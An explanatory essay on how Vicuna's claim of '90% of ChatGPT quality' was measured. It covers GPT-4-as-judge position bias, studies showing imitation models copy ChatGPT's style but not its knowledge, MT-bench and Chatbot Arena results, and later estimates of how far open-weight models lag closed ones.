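MBZUAI, one of the universities behind Vicuna, was less careful. In *Collaboration releases Vicuna* (2023), it put the chatbot at "90% of the subjective quality of ChatGPT", with no asterisk and no mention of GPT-4, which had done the judging. The word "subjective" gave some warning, but many readers must have assumed that the judges were people. The university also contrasted Vicuna's $300 training cost with more than $4 million for ChatGPT, without counting what Meta had spent on LLaMA.

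Vicuna also featured in a Google memo that became famous when it leaked. Luke Sernau, a senior engineer at Google, wrote it in early April, according to Fortune (2023). The research firm SemiAnalysis published the text on 4 May in Patel and Ahmad (2023), *Google "We Have No Moat, And Neither Does OpenAI"*. Sernau argued that Google had no moat, meaning an advantage that keeps competitors out, because open-source developers were doing things with $100 and 13 billion parameters that Google struggled to do with $10 million and 540 billion.

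Sernau called the Vicuna team's evaluation method "suspect" and put "parity" with Bard in quotation marks, though he thought the model "materially better than earlier variants". He also had evidence from a test of Koala, another LLaMA chatbot from Berkeley, in which human judges preferred Koala to ChatGPT or had no preference more than half the time. But he then described the best cheap models as "already largely indistinguishable from ChatGPT", which was the point in doubt. Patel and Ahmad wrote in their introduction that they disagreed with the memo.

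### Swapping the order of the answers

Wang and colleagues, who worked at Peking University, the University of Hong Kong and Tencent, tested GPT-4 as a judge. They gave it the original scoring prompt and ran each comparison twice, swapping the order of the two answers the second time. Vicuna beat ChatGPT on 51.3% of the 80 questions when its answer came first, but on only 23.8% when it came second. The verdict changed on 37 questions, nearly half. This is position bias, a judge's tendency to favour an answer because of where it appears in the prompt.

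GPT-4's verdicts were much more consistent when one chatbot was clearly better. Vicuna beat Alpaca on 92.5% of the questions whether its answer came first or second, and only four verdicts changed. In general, the order mattered a lot when GPT-4's two scores were within a point of each other, and much less when they were three or more points apart. ChatGPT's average lead over Vicuna in the original evaluation was about 0.7 points, so many of those verdicts were probably sensitive to the order.

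Averaging the results from both answer orders gives Vicuna a win rate of 37.5%, well above the 23.8% it got when its answer was shown second, as LMSYS had always done. The experiment therefore shows that the 90% figure was unreliable, but not that it was too high.

People often quote a more dramatic result from the same study, that Vicuna could beat ChatGPT on 66 of the 80 questions. The judge in that test was ChatGPT, not GPT-4. ChatGPT favoured the second answer so strongly that Vicuna won 82.5% of the questions when its answer was shown second and 2.5% when it was shown first.

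Three of the researchers also judged all 80 pairs themselves. They saw the answers in random order, used the same four criteria as GPT-4, and took the majority opinion as the correct verdict. They didn't report how many questions each chatbot won, so their paper has no human score to compare with the 90%. GPT-4, using the original prompt, agreed with the majority 52.7% of the time. Choosing at random between a win, a tie and a loss would agree about a third of the time. The individual annotators averaged 71.7%, but that figure is inflated because each annotator's own vote helped decide the majority.

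Agreement rose to 56.5% when GPT-4 had to explain its reasoning before giving scores, and to 62.5% when the researchers also averaged several judgements across both orders. It reached 73.8% only when they had people judge the fifth of the questions on which GPT-4 contradicted itself most.

### Copying ChatGPT's style

Even a judge with no position bias could be wrong about what makes an answer good. In *The False Promise of Imitating Proprietary Language Models* (2024), Gudibande, Wallace and colleagues, also at Berkeley, investigated what a model learns from fine-tuning on ChatGPT's answers. They listed Vicuna's 90% among the claims that had persuaded many people that open models were rapidly catching up.

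"The False Promise of Imitating Proprietary LLMs" tested newly trained imitation models, which are fine-tuned on a stronger model's outputs, rather than Vicuna itself. The largest was based on LLaMA-13B, and most of the training data came from ShareGPT, as Vicuna's had. About 70 crowd workers compared the models' answers with ChatGPT's on 255 prompts, without knowing which chatbot had written which. They rated about 70% of the best model's answers as equal to ChatGPT's or better. GPT-4's ratings were slightly lower but showed the same trends.

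Tests with right and wrong answers gave very different results. The researchers measured general knowledge, coding, school mathematics and factual recall, and found that training on a broad mix of ChatGPT conversations brought no improvement or even made the model worse. On Natural Questions, a test of facts that can be found in Wikipedia, LLaMA-13B scored 20, the imitation model 15 and ChatGPT 31.

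Gudibande and colleagues argued that the imitation models had learned ChatGPT's style but not its knowledge, and measured how closely the style matched. When ChatGPT answered with a list, LLaMA also used one 13% of the time and the imitation model 81%, close to the 83% for a second answer from ChatGPT itself. GPT-4 rated the tone as authoritative in 57% of LLaMA's answers and in 98% of both the imitation model's and ChatGPT's. In one example, the imitation model compared two machine-learning methods using ChatGPT's usual overview, numbered list and closing summary, but the content was completely wrong.

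Their explanation is that a model gets most of its knowledge from its first stage of training, which uses about a thousand times as much text as they had for imitation. Fine-tuning mainly teaches it how to present that knowledge. If the examples contain facts the model didn't learn in the first stage, it may even learn to guess. A crowd worker with a few minutes and no special expertise can easily miss the errors in a confident, well-organised answer.

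The argument has limits. Imitation did transfer knowledge when the examples targeted a particular skill. About 6,000 synthetic examples modelled on Natural Questions raised LLaMA-13B's score from 20 to 27. The imitation models also followed instructions far better than LLaMA and produced less toxic text. Style matters to users too, since someone who wants a polite email to a customer may care more about tone and structure than about factual recall.

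### The team's own study

Zheng, Hao Zhang and colleagues published a longer study of GPT-4 as a judge in June 2023. They wrote the 80 MT-bench questions by hand, each with a follow-up. They recruited 58 people, mostly graduate students, to compare answers from six models, and checked about 3,000 of their votes against GPT-4's.

With ties excluded, GPT-4 agreed with a human judge 85% of the time, while two humans agreed with each other 81% of the time. With ties included, the figures were 66% and 63%. The researchers had GPT-4 judge each pair in both orders and counted a changed verdict as a tie, so the 85% excludes those cases. Agreement rose from about 70% when two chatbots were closely matched to nearly 100% when one was far better.

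GPT-4 can beat the human figure just by siding with the majority, so its higher figure doesn't necessarily make it a better judge than a person. Suppose two people prefer answer A and a third prefers B. A judge who picks A agrees with two of the three people, but only one of the three pairs of people agrees.

The study handled position bias well, since judging the answers in both orders at least exposes it. It was less convincing as a response to Gudibande and colleagues, because a judge that agrees with people may also be swayed, as they are, by confident prose.

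Zheng and colleagues also reported GPT-4's other failings. On pairs of very similar answers, it gave the same verdict in both orders only 65% of the time, and 51% when asked for scores, as in the original prompt. They also padded 23 answers by repeating the items of a list in different words. GPT-4 chose the padded version in two cases, while ChatGPT and Anthropic's Claude chose it in 21 each. GPT-4 seemed to favour its own answers slightly, though there was too little data to be sure. In mathematics, it accepted a wrong answer in 14 of 20 trials, but in only three when given a reference solution.

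They also wrote that their study "largely neglects safety". Neither MT-bench nor the original Vicuna question set had a category for harmful requests, so a high score on either was no evidence that a chatbot would refuse them.

On MT-bench, GPT-4 gave Vicuna-13B an average of 6.39 out of 10 and ChatGPT 7.94. Vicuna's score was 80% of ChatGPT's, compared with 92% on the original questions. The Vicuna tested on MT-bench was trained on 125,000 conversations. The version behind the 90% claim was trained on 70,000, so it would probably have scored a little lower. According to LMSYS, Vicuna averaged 6.81 on the opening questions, or 84% of ChatGPT's score, but 5.96 on the follow-ups, or 76%.

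The gap also varied by subject. In the humanities, Vicuna won 47.5% of its contests with the other chatbots, not far behind ChatGPT's 53.8%. In mathematics, it won 18% and ChatGPT won 63.8%. On the MMLU exam, Vicuna scored 52.1% and ChatGPT scored 70.0%.

Zheng and colleagues also trained the 7-billion-parameter Vicuna on different amounts of data, which allows a more direct test of the argument about style.

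| Training data for the 7B model | MT-bench | MMLU |
|---|---|---|
| None (LLaMA-7B) | 2.74 | 35.2 |
| 3,000 selected conversations | 5.95 | 37.3 |
| Full ShareGPT set | 6.00 | 47.1 |

Training on the 3,000 conversations matched training on the full set almost exactly on MT-bench, but added only about two points on MMLU. This supports the critics' view that a model can learn to write answers that GPT-4 rates highly without learning much else. But the full set raised MMLU by nearly 12 points, which counts against the finding that more imitation data doesn't help.

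Differences in training may explain the conflict. The full Vicuna set had 370 million tokens, more than twice the largest set that Gudibande and colleagues used, and Vicuna was trained on it three times instead of once. They also reported a learning rate 100 times higher than Vicuna's, which may have damaged some of LLaMA's existing knowledge. The extra conversations may also have made Vicuna better at using its existing knowledge, which would fit their theory of fine-tuning. The gain was smaller for the 13B model, at about five points.

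### What users preferred

LMSYS turned the votes on Chatbot Arena into Elo ratings, a system that comes from chess, in which the gap between two players' ratings predicts how often each will win. LMSYS's *Chatbot Arena Leaderboard Updates (Week 2)* (2023) ranked Vicuna-13B fourth of 13 models, behind GPT-4, Claude and ChatGPT. By June, ChatGPT had a rating of 1130 and Vicuna 1061. The 69-point gap gives Vicuna's expected share of wins, with a tie counting as half:

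1 / (1 + 10^(69/400)) ≈ 0.40

The May ratings give the same result. The ratio of 1061 to 1130 (94%) is meaningless, because adding 1,000 points to every rating would change the ratio without changing any prediction.

Forty per cent was a strong result for a cheap university project. LLaMA-13B's rating of 826 implied that it would win only about 15% of its contests with ChatGPT. The votes are better evidence than the original evaluation because they came from thousands of people asking their own questions. But those people could have been as easily impressed by style as the crowd workers were.

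Comparing Vicuna with both LLaMA and ChatGPT shows how much the choice of test matters. The scores below come from the leaderboard LMSYS published in June. The last column gives the share of the gap between LLaMA and ChatGPT that Vicuna closed.

| Test | LLaMA-13B | Vicuna-13B | ChatGPT | Gap closed |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Arena rating | 826 | 1061 | 1130 | 77% |
| MT-bench | 2.61 | 6.39 | 7.94 | 71% |
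| MMLU | 47.0 | 52.1 | 70.0 | 22% |

Arena voting ended on 19 June, before the public release of the version trained on more data, so the votes probably cover an earlier Vicuna than the other two rows do. This is unlikely to explain much of the difference. Fine-tuning closed most of Vicuna's gap with ChatGPT when people or GPT-4 chose the answer they preferred, but less than a quarter of the gap on the exam.

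### Open models since Vicuna

Gudibande and colleagues concluded that open-model developers should work on better base models instead of collecting more of ChatGPT's answers. Later history largely fits that advice. SemiAnalysis later called Meta's Llama 2 70B "the first open model that approached the frontier". It was a new base model, more than five times the size of Vicuna-13B. In a Harvard lecture, *Open Language Models*, Lambert (2026) gave a timeline of the most important open-weight releases that goes from LLaMA to Llama 2 without mentioning Vicuna. The later entries come from companies that train their own base models, such as Mistral, DeepSeek and Alibaba.

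One of those releases was Kimi K3, which the Chinese company Moonshot AI brought out in July 2026. According to Interconnects' *Kimi K3*, it cut the gap between open and closed models from a disputed six to nine months to perhaps three to five. The article credits Moonshot with scaling up what developers already knew worked, including data, algorithms, architecture and tools. Imitation may still have played a part, since training data can include text written by other models.

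Researchers now usually express the gap as a delay, meaning the time since a closed model first reached the best open model's current score. Raschka (2026) calculated in *How Far Behind Are Open-Weight Models?* that on 3 December 2026 the delay was 93 days for Kimi K3.1 Pro and 177 days for Amazon's Ergo. The research group Epoch AI, which combines many tests into one index, found an average delay of four months since January 2026.

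The delay still depends on the test. Barry's *Open-weight AI models are 6-7 months behind on cyber* found a longer delay for cybersecurity, where the best open model was GLM-5.3 from the Chinese company Z.ai. *How far behind are open models?* analyzed 17 benchmarks and put the delay at four to six months on tests with public questions and eight to ten months on tests with private ones. Public questions can end up in training data, and developers can tune their models to do well on them, so the longer estimate may be closer to the real difference in ability.
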